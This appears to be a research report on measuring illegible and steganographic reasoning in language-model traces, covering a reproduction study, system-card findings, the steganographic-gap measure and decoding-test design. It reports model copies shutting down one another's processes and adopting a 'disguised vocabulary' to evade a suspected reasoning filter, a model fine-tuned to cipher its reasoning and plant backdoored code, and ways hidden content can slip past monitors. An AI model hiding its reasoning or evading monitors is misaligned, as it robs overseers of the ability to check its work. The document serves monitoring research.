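Bernick's *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a second attempt to reproduce Jose's results, also found no garbled traces from R1 on Novita. The worst trace, with a score of 5, is a very long attempt at a chemistry problem. The model keeps revising how the molecule is arranged in space and at one point writes "I'm going to give up on absolute configuration". The trace is tiring to read, but it is all in English and a chemist could follow it.

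QwQ's traces, however, were about as illegible as in the original study, and possibly more so. The hosting fault therefore does not explain all of Jose's findings, and QwQ is the model he used for both the truncation and resampling experiments.

QwQ's high scores may not mean what they seem to mean. When Bernick had GPT-4o score Jose's original R1 traces again, the scores were largely the same, so a change in the judge had not caused the difference between the two sets of R1 traces. But other models given the same instructions disagreed substantially with GPT-4o and with one another about QwQ's traces, so GPT-4o's consistency doesn't show that it was measuring the right thing.

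Some of the high illegibility scores were due to Chinese text. QwQ often switches to Chinese mid-reasoning, and traces with more than 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score. GPT-4o also mentioned the change of language more often when it gave a trace a worse score. But when Bernick had GPT-4o-mini translate the foreign passages in a random sample of these traces, it judged almost all of them coherent in context. That check relied on a second AI judge from the same company, but anyone who reads Chinese could repeat it.

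Scores were also worse for traces in which QwQ seemed confused and used many phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe I". Such traces are arguably the opposite of illegible, because a monitor can see exactly what the model is unsure about. Repetition showed no link with the scores. Bernick found these patterns by searching for particular words and characters, which long traces tend to contain more of, so the counts can't prove that hesitation or Chinese caused a bad score, although the judge often cited both in its explanations. Jose had also heard from others that the judge was giving bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

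These errors weaken the experiments that Jose still defends. His truncation test cut each trace where the judge's score first reached 6. If the judge was reacting to Chinese, some cuts may have removed good reasoning in Chinese, which would be expected to lower accuracy. The near-zero correlation is also less informative than it looks, because the score combines confusion, switches to Chinese and actual gibberish. A confused model is more likely to be wrong, whereas a model that switches to Chinese may be no worse off, so the combined score could hide a real effect of any one of the three.

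Bernick also gave QwQ complete traces and sampled several answers from each. The more illegible traces led to more correct answers, but this advantage disappeared when Bernick controlled for length. Longer traces contain more work and more text that the judge could mark as illegible. Any experiment on illegible text therefore needs to control for length, and Jose's truncation test changed the length of every trace it cut.

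### How common illegible traces are in 2026 models

OpenAI does not give the public access to its models' raw traces, so outsiders have mostly looked for strange traces in open models. The best evidence about the strongest closed models comes from their developers.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to their *System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The difficulty is usually jargon or a telegraphic style, but in rare cases a passage is almost completely illegible.

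The clearest examples come from training. Anthropic used AI tools to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries. In a few training environments with very long reasoning, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. In the most extreme case, a card puzzle, most of the long attempts near the end of training started in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible.

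The published extract from that puzzle is hard to read, but it doesn't look like random tokens. It is full of compounds such as "9♥-celled", which seems to mean that the nine of hearts occupies a spare cell, and skull emojis seem to mark plans that fail. The same cards and column numbers recur, and a patient reader who knew the game could probably work out some of the argument. Anthropic also observed this kind of text in its own training runs, so an outside hosting company can't have caused it. This is much better evidence of a real dialect than anything in Jose's R1 traces. Most of it looks like compression, with the meaning still tied to the cards.

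In one incident, copies of Mythos 5 appear to have changed their wording on purpose. Anthropic had set several copies to work on mathematics problems, and a fault put them in the same workspace, where they began to shut down one another's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for forbidden keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". They meant this to get past the filter, so it isn't evidence of a code shared between copies. But it does show that a model can decide to disguise its reasoning because of its surroundings, with no change in its training.

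Anthropic also tests each model in about 2,900 simulated conversations, which an AI judge scores. One score is for "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as thinking that is unlike a human's and difficult to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on this than three earlier Claude models. The scores depend on the scenarios Anthropic chose, so they don't show what percentage of traces are illegible, and Anthropic regards them as useful mainly for comparing models.

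In another test, Anthropic used mathematics and physics questions with a limited number of known solutions and checked whether a judge could find one of those solutions in the traces of correct answers. The judge found one about as often for Mythos 5, despite its denser reasoning, as for other recent Claude models. The card puzzle suggests that the worst passages appear in much longer work than such questions usually require.

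In the simulated conversations, the judge came from the same model family as the writer. Claude Mythos Preview scored its own sessions and Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 then judged the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, so a model whose own traces are unusually dense was judging its successor's. Like the Gemini judges that Emmons and colleagues used, these judges could miss a dialect shared within their family, and the scores would then be too low.

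The simulated conversations may also miss the settings where illegible text is most common. Anthropic acknowledges limited coverage of very long sessions, and most of the sessions are in English. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This is a different problem from illegibility, since a model with good control could leave something out and still write clear English.

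The available figures for OpenAI's models measure the share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script. This share was 0.016% in GPT-5 and 0.55% in GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which is roughly a 34-fold increase from a very low base. As QwQ's Chinese shows, the share can't be read as a rate of illegibility, because it would include coherent Russian but miss an English word used in a private sense.

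According to the developers' documents, recent frontier models do produce traces that nobody can easily read, mainly in long reasoning, and traces from at least one developer's models became harder to read in 2026. It is still unclear how often such traces occur in ordinary use.

### A checklist before any decoding test

These checks cost little compared with a decoding test, and Jose's experience suggests doing them first.

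1. Fix the provider. OpenRouter can send requests for the same model to different companies, and it doesn't choose between them at random, so collecting more samples won't necessarily average out the differences. Name one company in the settings and record it along with the precision of the weights. Even a single company can change its setup without notice. It's safer to run the model on hardware you control, which can include rented machines.

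2. Compare benchmark scores. Run a standard test on the hosted model and check the result against the developer's published score or against another host. Use the test in its usual form, because Jose's version of GPQA Diamond had no answer options and its results can't be compared with published ones. A low score is a strong warning. A normal score is less reassuring, since reduced precision can change a model's behaviour without changing its accuracy.

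3. Vary the temperature. First make sure that the setting has any effect, because some hosts may ignore it. If the strange words disappear at a slightly lower temperature and accuracy holds up, they were probably unlikely choices that the model didn't need. Words that the model relies on should mostly survive.

4. Use two judges from different companies, and at least one that is not related to the writer. Ask them separately about foreign languages, confusion and meaningless text, so that one score doesn't have to cover all three. Include some clear traces in Chinese or another language to see whether the judges mark them down.

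5. Read a random sample yourself, with translations where you need them. The worst-scoring traces show what the judge dislikes, but not what the model usually writes. If a fifth of all traces are gibberish, 20 random ones will almost certainly include some. If only one in a hundred is, a sample of 20 will miss the problem about 82% of the time, and you'll need the judges' scores to help you find it.

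## Measuring how much more one reader gets from a trace than another

A trace that passes these checks may still be far more useful to one reader than to another. To measure the difference, an investigator needs a definition of information that, unlike the standard one, depends on the reader.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate why this assumption matters with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans because enough computation would decrypt them, but a reader who can't break the encryption learns almost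 nothing from them.

Their alternative, usable information, measures how much a text improves the predictions of a particular kind of reader. The reader gives each possible outcome a probability *p* and receives a penalty of −log *p* for the outcome that occurs, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Usable information is the lowest average penalty that this kind of reader can achieve without the text, minus the lowest it can achieve with the text.

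Suppose a message states whether a coin landed heads or tails. Without the message, the best a reader can do is give each side a probability of 1/2, for a penalty of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). If the plain message leads the reader to give the true side a probability of 0.9 every time, the penalty falls to 0.15 bits, so the message contains 0.85 bits of usable information for that reader. If the message is encrypted and the reader can't decrypt it, the penalty stays at 1 bit, so the usable information is zero. Shannon's measure gives the same value for both versions.

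Decrypting a message increases its usable information, even though no processing can increase its Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that these facts don't conflict because processing adds no new information but can make existing information easier to use. For the same reason, a reader with a translator or more time may get more from the same trace.

Readers in this theory can ignore a text, so on average a text can't make their predictions worse. A single text still can, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. For example, a misleading trace can lead a reader to abandon a correct answer. Usable information is therefore best measured over many traces.

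### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues adapt this idea to compare two readers of the same trace. The Receiver may know a code, and the Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't know it. When a model writes a trace for its own use, the model is also the Receiver, so a test can use a copy of it in that role.

They also replace the penalty with any score the investigator cares about, such as the percentage of correct answers, because probabilities from different models are hard to compare. Their definition, slightly simplified here, uses the following symbols.

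| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *X* | What both readers see apart from the trace, such as the question |
| *Z* | The trace |
| *Y* | The correct answer |
| *u* | The score for a response, for instance 1 if it matches *Y* and 0 if not |
| *V* | Everything a given reader is able to do with what it sees |
| *U*(*X*) | The best average score *u* that anything in *V* achieves from *X* alone |
| *U*(*X*, *Z*) | The best average score that anything in *V* achieves from *X* and *Z* together |
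| *I* | The reader's gain from the trace, *U*(*X*, *Z*) − *U*(*X*) |

Each reader has its own *V* and therefore its own gain. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = *I*(Receiver) − *I*(Sentinel)

The normalised gap divides this by the Receiver's gain:

Δ / *I*(Receiver) = 1 − *I*(Sentinel) / *I*(Receiver)

Suppose a trace raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means the Sentinel's gain is three quarters smaller than the Receiver's.

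The normalised gap doesn't show how large the gains are. If a trace raised the Receiver's accuracy by 2 points and the Sentinel's by half a point, the normalised gap would also be 0.75, but the difference would hardly matter and could easily be due to chance. Anyone reporting a normalised gap should also report the two gains.

Nobody can test everything a reader can do, so Anwar and colleagues use prompts to estimate how much each reader gains from the trace. Each reader answers the question with and without the trace and, in most of the experiments, has to answer immediately. A reader that does worse with the trace is given a gain of zero. The estimated gap is too large if the prompt fails to bring out the Sentinel's full ability, and too small if it fails to bring out the Receiver's.

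### Experiments with planted codes

To test the measure, researchers need traces that they know contain a code. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Anwar and colleagues therefore planted their own codes.

In the simplest experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote traces for several sets of problems, including grade-school mathematics. The researchers had the model spell out all numbers as words and then put a random share of the words into Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The same model was both Receiver and Sentinel. These are the results for the mathematics problems, with gains and gaps in percentage points.

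| Share of words in cipher | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 59.4 | −1.0 | −0.02 |
| 25% | 58.6 | 53.4 | 5.2 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 58.8 | 34.9 | 23.9 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 58.6 | 15.5 | 43.1 | 0.74 |
| All | 59.2 | 0 | 59.2 | 1.00 |

The gap grows smoothly with the amount of cipher, but the experimenters created it by showing the ciphered text only to the Sentinel, while the Receiver always read the original. The experiment therefore shows that the measure responds sensibly to a known difference between readers, but not that a model can read its own cipher, since no reader had to do that. Fully ciphered traces lowered the Sentinel's accuracy on the problems from 32.2% without them to 27.6% with them.

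A second experiment gave both readers the same text. The researchers trained three versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on puzzles about tracking a coin through a series of flips. The first version wrote ordinary traces. The second replaced "heads" and "tails" with one codeword each, and the third had two codewords for each side, including the second version's pair.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
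|---|---|---|
| Four-codeword model | Ordinary model | 0.92 |
| Two-codeword model | Ordinary model | 0.70 |
| Four-codeword model | Two-codeword model | 0.29 |
| Any of the three | The same model | About 0 |

The three versions have the same base model, but the ordinary one gained only about 4 points from the four-codeword traces, compared with 52 for the model that wrote them. So sharing a base model didn't let a reader understand a convention the writer had learned afterwards, at least when the reader had to answer immediately.

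The number of unfamiliar words doesn't predict the gap. Two codewords were unfamiliar to the ordinary model in the two-codeword traces, and two were unfamiliar to the two-codeword model in the four-codeword traces, yet the normalised gap was 0.70 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. One likely reason is that the two-codeword model could decode half the vocabulary. The last word of a trace gives the answer, and some traces would have ended on a word this model could decode.

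This experiment comes closest of the set to showing a code shared between copies, because the copy read the same words as the Sentinel and got much more from them. But the researchers had chosen the codewords and trained the models to use them, so the results don't show how often a model would develop such a convention by itself.

### Relatives of GPT-4.1 reading its cipher

A third experiment used larger models and gave the readers a different task from the writer's. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write its traces in a substitution cipher while it solved programming problems. The model also had to plant a flaw in each program that only one secret input would trigger. The readers then tried to recover that input from the trace. The fine-tuned model was the Receiver, and four other OpenAI models took turns as the Sentinel.

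The table gives the percentage of secrets each model recovered with the trace, and the normalised gap when that model was the Sentinel, after fine-tuning on 5,000 and on 6,000 examples.

| Reader | Recovered (5,000) | Normalised gap (5,000) | Recovered (6,000) | Normalised gap (6,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (Receiver) | 87.3% | – | 23.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3% | 0.10 | 24.7% | 0.20 |
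| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.7% | 0.21 | 27.1% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 30.3% | 0.65 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.7% | 0.55 | 15.3% | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1, from which the researchers made the writer, did almost as well as the writer after 5,000 examples, and the newer GPT-5 did much worse. One possible explanation is that related models can read one another's ciphered text more easily, perhaps because they split it into tokens in the same way. Another is that GPT-5 refused the task. Anwar and colleagues found that GPT-5 models often returned nothing, even when the prompt described the task as decoding, and they suspect a safety guardrail against obfuscated text. The experiment can't separate these explanations because an empty response scores the same as a failed attempt.

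The cipher also left digits unchanged, and the secret inputs in the published examples are mostly numbers. The researchers excluded traces that contained the whole secret word for word, but a reader might still have worked out some secrets without deciphering any letters.

A normalised gap can be misleading, as the last column shows. With GPT-5 as the Sentinel, it reaches its maximum of 1.00 after 6,000 examples, but the raw gap falls from 56.3 points after 5,000 examples to 23.5, because the Receiver could no longer read most of the traces either. The recovery rates at 6,000 examples are all multiples of 1/85, which would fit 17 traces read five times each. If so, the score of 1.00 is based on only four traces that the fine-tuned Receiver could read and GPT-5 could not.

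GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini recovered slightly more secrets than the Receiver at that point. Their gaps are still positive because the measure subtracts the secrets they guessed without seeing the trace.

### Different questions, different gaps

The same trace can have a gap near zero for one question and a very large gap for another. Anwar and colleagues repeated the Rot13 experiment but left the numbers as digits, which the cipher doesn't change. They also inserted a sentence, such as a remark that the model is being tested, into about half of the traces. Readers had to either solve the mathematics problem or say whether the trace mentioned a test.

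When every word was in cipher, the Sentinel solved 90.0% of the problems and the Receiver 90.6%, so the digits and equations were enough to solve most of them. But when asked whether the trace mentioned a test, the Sentinel was right only 50.4% of the time, about chance, while the Receiver was right 95.2% of the time. An investigator who checked only the mathematics would have wrongly concluded that the Sentinel could read these traces. It could not detect mentions of a test, which are the kind of sentence a safety monitor most needs to find.

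An investigator can reduce this risk by asking more questions, but can't remove it. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, a trace could contain an encrypted message that affects none of the answers but matters for a question not on the list. Adding a question never makes hiding easier, since the message then has to be irrelevant to that question too.

They also prove that a test can miss a real gap if it leaves something out. Suppose a trace secretly records only whether the right answer, yes or no, matches a coin toss that the Receiver will see later. In a test without the coin, the message is useless even to a reader who can decrypt it, so the measured gap is zero. Once both readers can see the coin, the Receiver gets every answer right and the Sentinel does no better than before. The test should therefore include whatever the model would have in real use, such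 as files, tools or web pages.

### More thinking time, and codes that are open to everyone

Most of the readers in these experiments had to answer within ten tokens, too few to work out a code. In tests with two sizes of Qwen model, the gap shrank when Anwar and colleagues made the Sentinel think for longer about the two-codeword traces. But a reader with more time might solve the coin puzzle from the question alone, and the calculation would wrongly count that as information gained from the trace. So the researchers also checked how often the Sentinel wrote out the correct meaning of the codewords, and found that this rose with thinking time.

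In this test, the Sentinel's prompt included an instruction to decode any codewords it found, which an ordinary monitor might not do. Still, part of the gap in the earlier experiments must come from how hard the code is to read at a glance, so anyone reporting a result needs to state how long each reader had. Giving the Sentinel a paraphrase from a model trained to make the traces clear also nearly eliminated the gap.

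Some encodings produce no gap even for a hurried reader. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned to summarise a loan application and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the training data, the right decision depended on the applicant's nationality. Training pushed the model towards a warm tone for one nationality and a critical tone for the other, and penalised any mention of nationality. The base model, without this training, acted as the Sentinel.

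Both models predicted 88% of the decisions correctly from the summaries. The tone carried the information, but any capable reader could use it. The normalised gap was −1.00, meaning the Sentinel gained twice as much as the Receiver. Since both reached the same accuracy, the Sentinel must have started from a lower baseline.

Neither model could tell the applicant's nationality from a summary, although the writer had learned to vary its tone by nationality. A person who knew what each tone stood for could presumably have told easily. So a text can contain information that neither reader gets from it. Anwar and colleagues also note that in an earlier loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model began with an open encoding of this kind and switched to a private one after much more training. A gap of zero may therefore not last as training continues.

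### What a gap can't show

If the Sentinel is weak, a real code can go undetected. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the Sentinel in the graded cipher experiment, plain traces raised its accuracy on the mathematics problems from 14.8% to 92.7%, a gain of 77.9 points. The larger Receiver gained only 58.8 points because it could already solve more of the problems without them, so the gap was −19.1 points. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was still slightly negative, at −2.5 points. The theory allows for a negative gap. Xu and colleagues show that a more capable kind of reader never predicts worse than a less capable one, but it may have less to gain.

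A Sentinel that isn't used to the writer's style can have the opposite effect. Anwar and colleagues planted six encodings in loan summaries and found that the Receiver's accuracy exceeded the Sentinel's by 27 to 52 points. This difference gives the gap only if both readers would do equally well without the summaries. The largest difference came from a code in the capitalisation of headings. The Sentinel judged 48% of those summaries correctly, compared with 68% of ordinary ones. The summaries with coded headings were longer and more hedged than the ones the Sentinel had trained on, and it approved the loans regardless of the finances.

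The Sentinel's accuracy rose to 65% when it was asked to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding. This removed about a third of the gap without any decoding, so some of what had looked like hidden information was just an unfamiliar way of writing. The size of a gap can therefore depend as much on which readers are compared, and how well they are matched, as on the trace.

Even a large gap between well-chosen readers doesn't show that the writer concealed anything. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a signal made by adding random noise to a 0 or a 1. A reader that picks whichever value is nearer is right 69% of the time, and one that always answers 1 is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points, although the signal contains no code. A trace full of dense algebra would also produce a gap if the Sentinel were bad at algebra.

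A harmless dialect, such as "lantern" for "carry", can also produce a gap, because a copy may be able to follow the sum when an outsider can't. Anwar and colleagues define any trace with a positive gap as steganographic, so such a trace would still count. They acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish deliberate hiding from an accidental difference between readers, and recommend trying several Sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with very capable Sentinels, lack of skill becomes a less likely explanation, but dialect remains possible, because even a very capable outsider may have no way of knowing what "lantern" means.

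*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* defines steganography more narrowly. Under its definition, the coin-flip traces are encoded but not steganographic, because anyone can see that the words are odd. A gap between readers can't distinguish encoded traces from steganographic ones, because it measures what readers do with a trace, not how the trace looks. The paper gives three possible reasons why production models haven't shown steganographic reasoning: training rarely rewards it, models may lack the necessary control over their traces, or the skill may be hard to learn. So for now, skill and dialect are more likely than intent to explain a gap in a production model. Evidence of intent would have to come from something other than the gap, such as finding that the odd wording appears mainly when the model believes someone is monitoring it.

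A small gap doesn't prove that the trace has no hidden content, since the Receiver could pretend not to understand it. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than failing an ordinary test on purpose. A Receiver that ignored its own trace would look suspicious, so it would have to do about as well as the Sentinel. Investigators can make that harder by keeping the Sentinel's identity secret or using several Sentinels.

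### Conditions of use and the classical alternative

Anwar and colleagues set three conditions for using the measure. Investigators must be able to capture the trace and replay the same text to each reader. They must be able to observe and score what each reader does, without letting it do real damage. Any hidden content must affect the readers' decisions during the test. Reasoning traces usually meet the first two conditions if the investigator has access to the raw text and a copy of the model. The third is not met if a hidden instruction takes effect only weeks later or in a situation the test doesn't include.

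Classical steganalysis, the statistical search for hidden messages, requires a sample of text known to contain no hidden messages, which nobody has for reasoning traces. It doesn't require a Receiver or a question with a known answer.

The two approaches are directly related when readers are asked only whether a message contains a secret. Suppose half of the messages do, so guessing is right half the time. The Receiver knows the code and is always right, a gain of 1/2 over guessing. The Sentinel's best possible accuracy is (1 + *T*)/2, where *T* is the total variation distance between the distributions of secret and innocent messages, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The Sentinel's gain is therefore *T*/2, and the normalised gap is 1 − *T*. If *T* is 0.2, the Sentinel is right 60% of the time and the normalised gap is 0.8. If *T* is 0, no statistical test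 can detect the code and the normalised gap is 1.

Statistical detection and the steganographic gap miss different things. A sender can usually escape statistical detection by hiding less, and *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes this trade-off between stealth and the amount sent. But a single hidden bit could still produce a large steganographic gap if it determines the answer, since it could raise the Receiver's accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 50% to 100%. A statistical detector could find a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text, but the gap wouldn't reveal it, because knowing the company doesn't help a reader solve the problem. Statistical checks also take far fewer resources, so Anwar and colleagues suggest using them to screen large numbers of texts and comparing readers only in cases that need closer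 study.

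## Running a decoding test with independent readers

Comparing two readers can show that one gets more from a trace than the other, but not why. An outsider may not know the writer's conventions, or may lack the skill to follow the argument or the time to work it out. A decoding test separates these causes by giving the same trace to several readers that differ from the writer in different ways. The investigator chooses the readers, the question, the controls and how to present the trace, preferably before seeing any results.

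### Choosing the readers

A decoding test can start with a copy of the model that wrote the trace, because the copy has every convention that training could have taught the writer. If even the copy can't decode the trace, the investigator may have asked in the wrong way. The next reader can be a related model, such as one from another training run on the same base, which serves as the unfamiliar partner does in cross-play. If it reads the trace as well as the copy does, the convention probably comes from the training they share.

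The most important comparison is with an outsider of equal skill. Benchmark scores are a poor way to find one, because a model can be good at solving problems but bad at handling another model's reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, inserted reasoning about a different problem into the traces of 15 open models, using mathematics problems that all 15 could solve undisturbed. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best average on mathematics benchmarks, recovered and reached the right answer 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models, did so 98.4% of the time. Without a trace, a well-matched outsider solves about as many of the test problems as the copy does. It also gains about as much as the copy from plain English traces written by a third model.

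Using a weaker model as a reader shows how much the trace spells out. If the weaker model can't follow the trace, that alone is little evidence of a code, because the trace may just be terse.

For the last reader, the investigator fine-tunes an outsider on a few thousand of the writer's traces from problems outside the test. If this reader succeeds where the untrained outsider fails, a reader can learn the writer's conventions from examples. But the training may also have taught it to solve such problems unaided, so the investigator needs to score it again without a trace. Training a second version of the outsider on another model's plain traces and comparing the two also helps.

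An outside reader fine-tuned on the writer's traces can fail even when there is no code to learn. Li and Goyal gave ten models the opening of a stronger model's trace, on problems the ten models had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help. The results were no better when the opening came from the model whose traces the reader had been trained on. Even with ordinary traces, familiarity with the writer's style did not make up for a lack of ability.

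### Choosing the question

The final answer is the easiest thing to score, but a reader can get it right by solving the problem without the trace or by copying the trace's last line. Problems that the writer solved wrongly can help, because a reader who gives the same unusual wrong answer almost certainly got it from the trace. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave five models the same traces for 100 medical calculations and found that agreement between their answers rose from 25% to as much as 66%, partly because models agreed on wrong answers.

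An intermediate step is harder to copy. For the shop that sells pens in packs of 12, an investigator might cut the trace after "vier packs" and ask how many packs the customer needs. Tasks such as date arithmetic suit this kind of question because a program can calculate the correct value at every step.

Intermediate questions also help because a model may settle on its answer long before writing it down. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze described in text. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. When the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. A copy may therefore give the right final answer from a passage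 that doesn't state it, and the tester needs the outsiders' scores on the same passage to tell whether only a copy can do this.

Questions about the writer's intentions matter most for safety, but the investigator has to know the true answer and can do this by planting it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a certain wrong option. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, selected a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then deleted the hint from the prompt and gave the same model longer and longer openings of the trace. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the hinted option.

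The copy had picked up an influence that the text never mentions. But the panel had no outsiders, so the experiment can't show whether only a copy could have done this. The openings may have contained one-sided arguments that would sway any reader. Adding outsiders would make the same design a decoding test.

Asking readers to rate a trace's clarity can't replace any of these questions, because the ratings measure how understandable the trace seems, and a reader can be wrong about how well they understand it. Pal and colleagues had 15 researchers in computing and healthcare rate traces for clarity, partly because many of the researchers lacked the medical knowledge to use the traces.

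### Replaying a trace and quoting it

For each token, every layer of a language model calculates a set of numbers from that token and the ones before it. These numbers depend only on the weights and the exact sequence so far, and the model calculates the probabilities for the next token from them alone. The only random step is the software's draw of the next token from those probabilities.

A copy can therefore recreate the state the writer was in when it produced a word. If it receives the same system prompt, question, formatting markers and trace up to "lantern", it calculates the same numbers as the writer did, apart from small rounding differences between machines. It can then continue the sum as the writer would have.

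Quoting the trace does not restore that state. If the investigator pastes "lantern the 95 minutes on" into a message and asks what "lantern" means, as people have asked o3 about its odd words, different tokens come before the passage and a marker labels it as a user's words. The network therefore calculates different numbers for "lantern", which is one reason a copy may fail to explain a word it uses correctly in a replay.

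An exact replay requires the saved tokens, because software may divide the same text differently the second time. It also requires the tool results, earlier messages and old reasoning, which the host may remove before the model receives it. If the original run recorded the probability of each token, the replay should give nearly the same values.

If the question concerns something in the writer's prompt, such as a planted hint, a full replay would spoil the test by showing it to the copy. Deleting it from the prompt, as Macar and colleagues did, makes the replay approximate.

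An outsider has no earlier state to return to, so the nearest equivalent is to put the trace where the outsider's own reasoning would go, in the outsider's own format, as Pal and colleagues did. A fair test uses the same mode for every reader, either replay or quotation. Running the whole panel in both modes is better still, because a copy's advantage may appear only when the trace replaces its own reasoning, and asking copies to explain quoted passages would miss it.

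A model may ignore text inserted into its reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were about to commit blackmail in a fictional scenario. Sentences that the same model had written in another run had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning 27.6% of the time, about as often as sentences from other models. When the model itself generated a sentence with the same meaning at that point, the sentence had no visible effect only 11.4% of the time.

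The presentation also includes how long the reader has to answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut traces from three models into ten parts each and gave four weaker models increasingly long portions. In one version the reader had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning first. The table covers competition mathematics problems that the writer solved and the reader also got right at some point.

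| How the reader answered | When the reader first got it right |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 94.5% of the time, only once the trace had stated the answer |
| After more reasoning | 88.1% of the time, before the trace had stated the answer |

An immediate answer on such problems mostly shows whether the reader can find a number in the text. A reader with time to think can build on a partial argument, but its own ability then affects the score, so both versions are worth running. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even readers that had to answer immediately were often right before the trace gave the answer, probably because they already knew it.

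### Adding the controls

In the **no trace** condition, readers get an empty reasoning section, and everything else stays the same, including the time allowed. This is the baseline for each reader's gain, and so for the steganographic gap.

One control is to give the reader a shuffled trace, with the sentences in random order in one version and the words shuffled too in a second. The reader still gets every number and every odd word. If its score hardly changes, it was probably picking out numbers without following the argument.

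**A trace from another problem** is not a neutral control, because it can mislead the reader. When Okcu and colleagues moved reasoning from one decision in the maze to another, the model's forced choice followed the transplanted reasoning. In Li and Goyal's tests, a passage about another problem cut the models' average success on easy mathematics from 100% to 74.9%. If an investigator used it as the baseline, a useless trace could look helpful just because it did less harm. This control is better used on the writer, to test whether that model needs the content of its trace or only the extra tokens.

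Pal and colleagues had another model delete every explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning. This keeps the rest of the reasoning, but it changes the text and could damage a code. Cutting the trace just before the answer first appears leaves the earlier wording intact but removes any later checking. With either method, someone should read a sample to look for indirect statements of the answer, such as "it must be three dozen" when the answer is 36.

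The panel should also read some traces in which the investigator has planted a simple code. If the copy shows no advantage on those, the test isn't sensitive enough for a negative result to mean much.

### A test on 84,396 traces

Roytburg and colleagues gave weaker models growing portions of traces. Twelve open reasoning models each attempted 7,033 problems: 5,000 in competition mathematics, 448 in graduate-level science and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The main readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion.

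The test used only traces that had reached the right answer. A reader received the first three sentences, then the first six, and so on to the end. Each portion appeared as the start of the reader's own reply, which it could continue for up to 1,024 tokens. If it still gave no usable answer, the software prompted it for one. Llama needed this prompt for about 98% of its science and logic answers, and 14.8% of Phi's logic answers were unusable even after the prompt. Leaving out unusable answers barely changed the ranking of the writers, but a smaller test should always report them separately from wrong answers.

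The researchers sorted the portions into 50 bins by how much of the trace they covered. Let *μ*(*x*) be the readers' average accuracy after the first *x*% of a writer's traces. First-order transfer utility is the average over all the bins:

FOTU = (1/50) Σ *μ*(*x*), for *x* = 2, 4, …, 100

If readers are right 20% of the time throughout the first half of the traces and 80% throughout the second, FOTU is 0.5. The formula doesn't subtract the readers' accuracy without a trace, so FOTU can be used to compare writers but doesn't measure how much the traces improve accuracy.

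Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the help is spread. For each trace, the researchers noted the bin in which the reader first got the answer right, leaving out traces where it never did. If *h*(*x*) is the share of traces for which this happened in bin *x*, then

SOTU = −Σ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*) / log 50

They calculated this for each reader and averaged the results. SOTU is 0 if every first success falls in the same bin, and 1 if they are spread evenly over all 50 bins. If half are in one bin and half in another, it is log 2 / log 50, or about 0.18. A writer that put the answer in its first sentence would have a high FOTU but a low SOTU.

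| Writer | Accuracy | FOTU rank | SOTU rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 |
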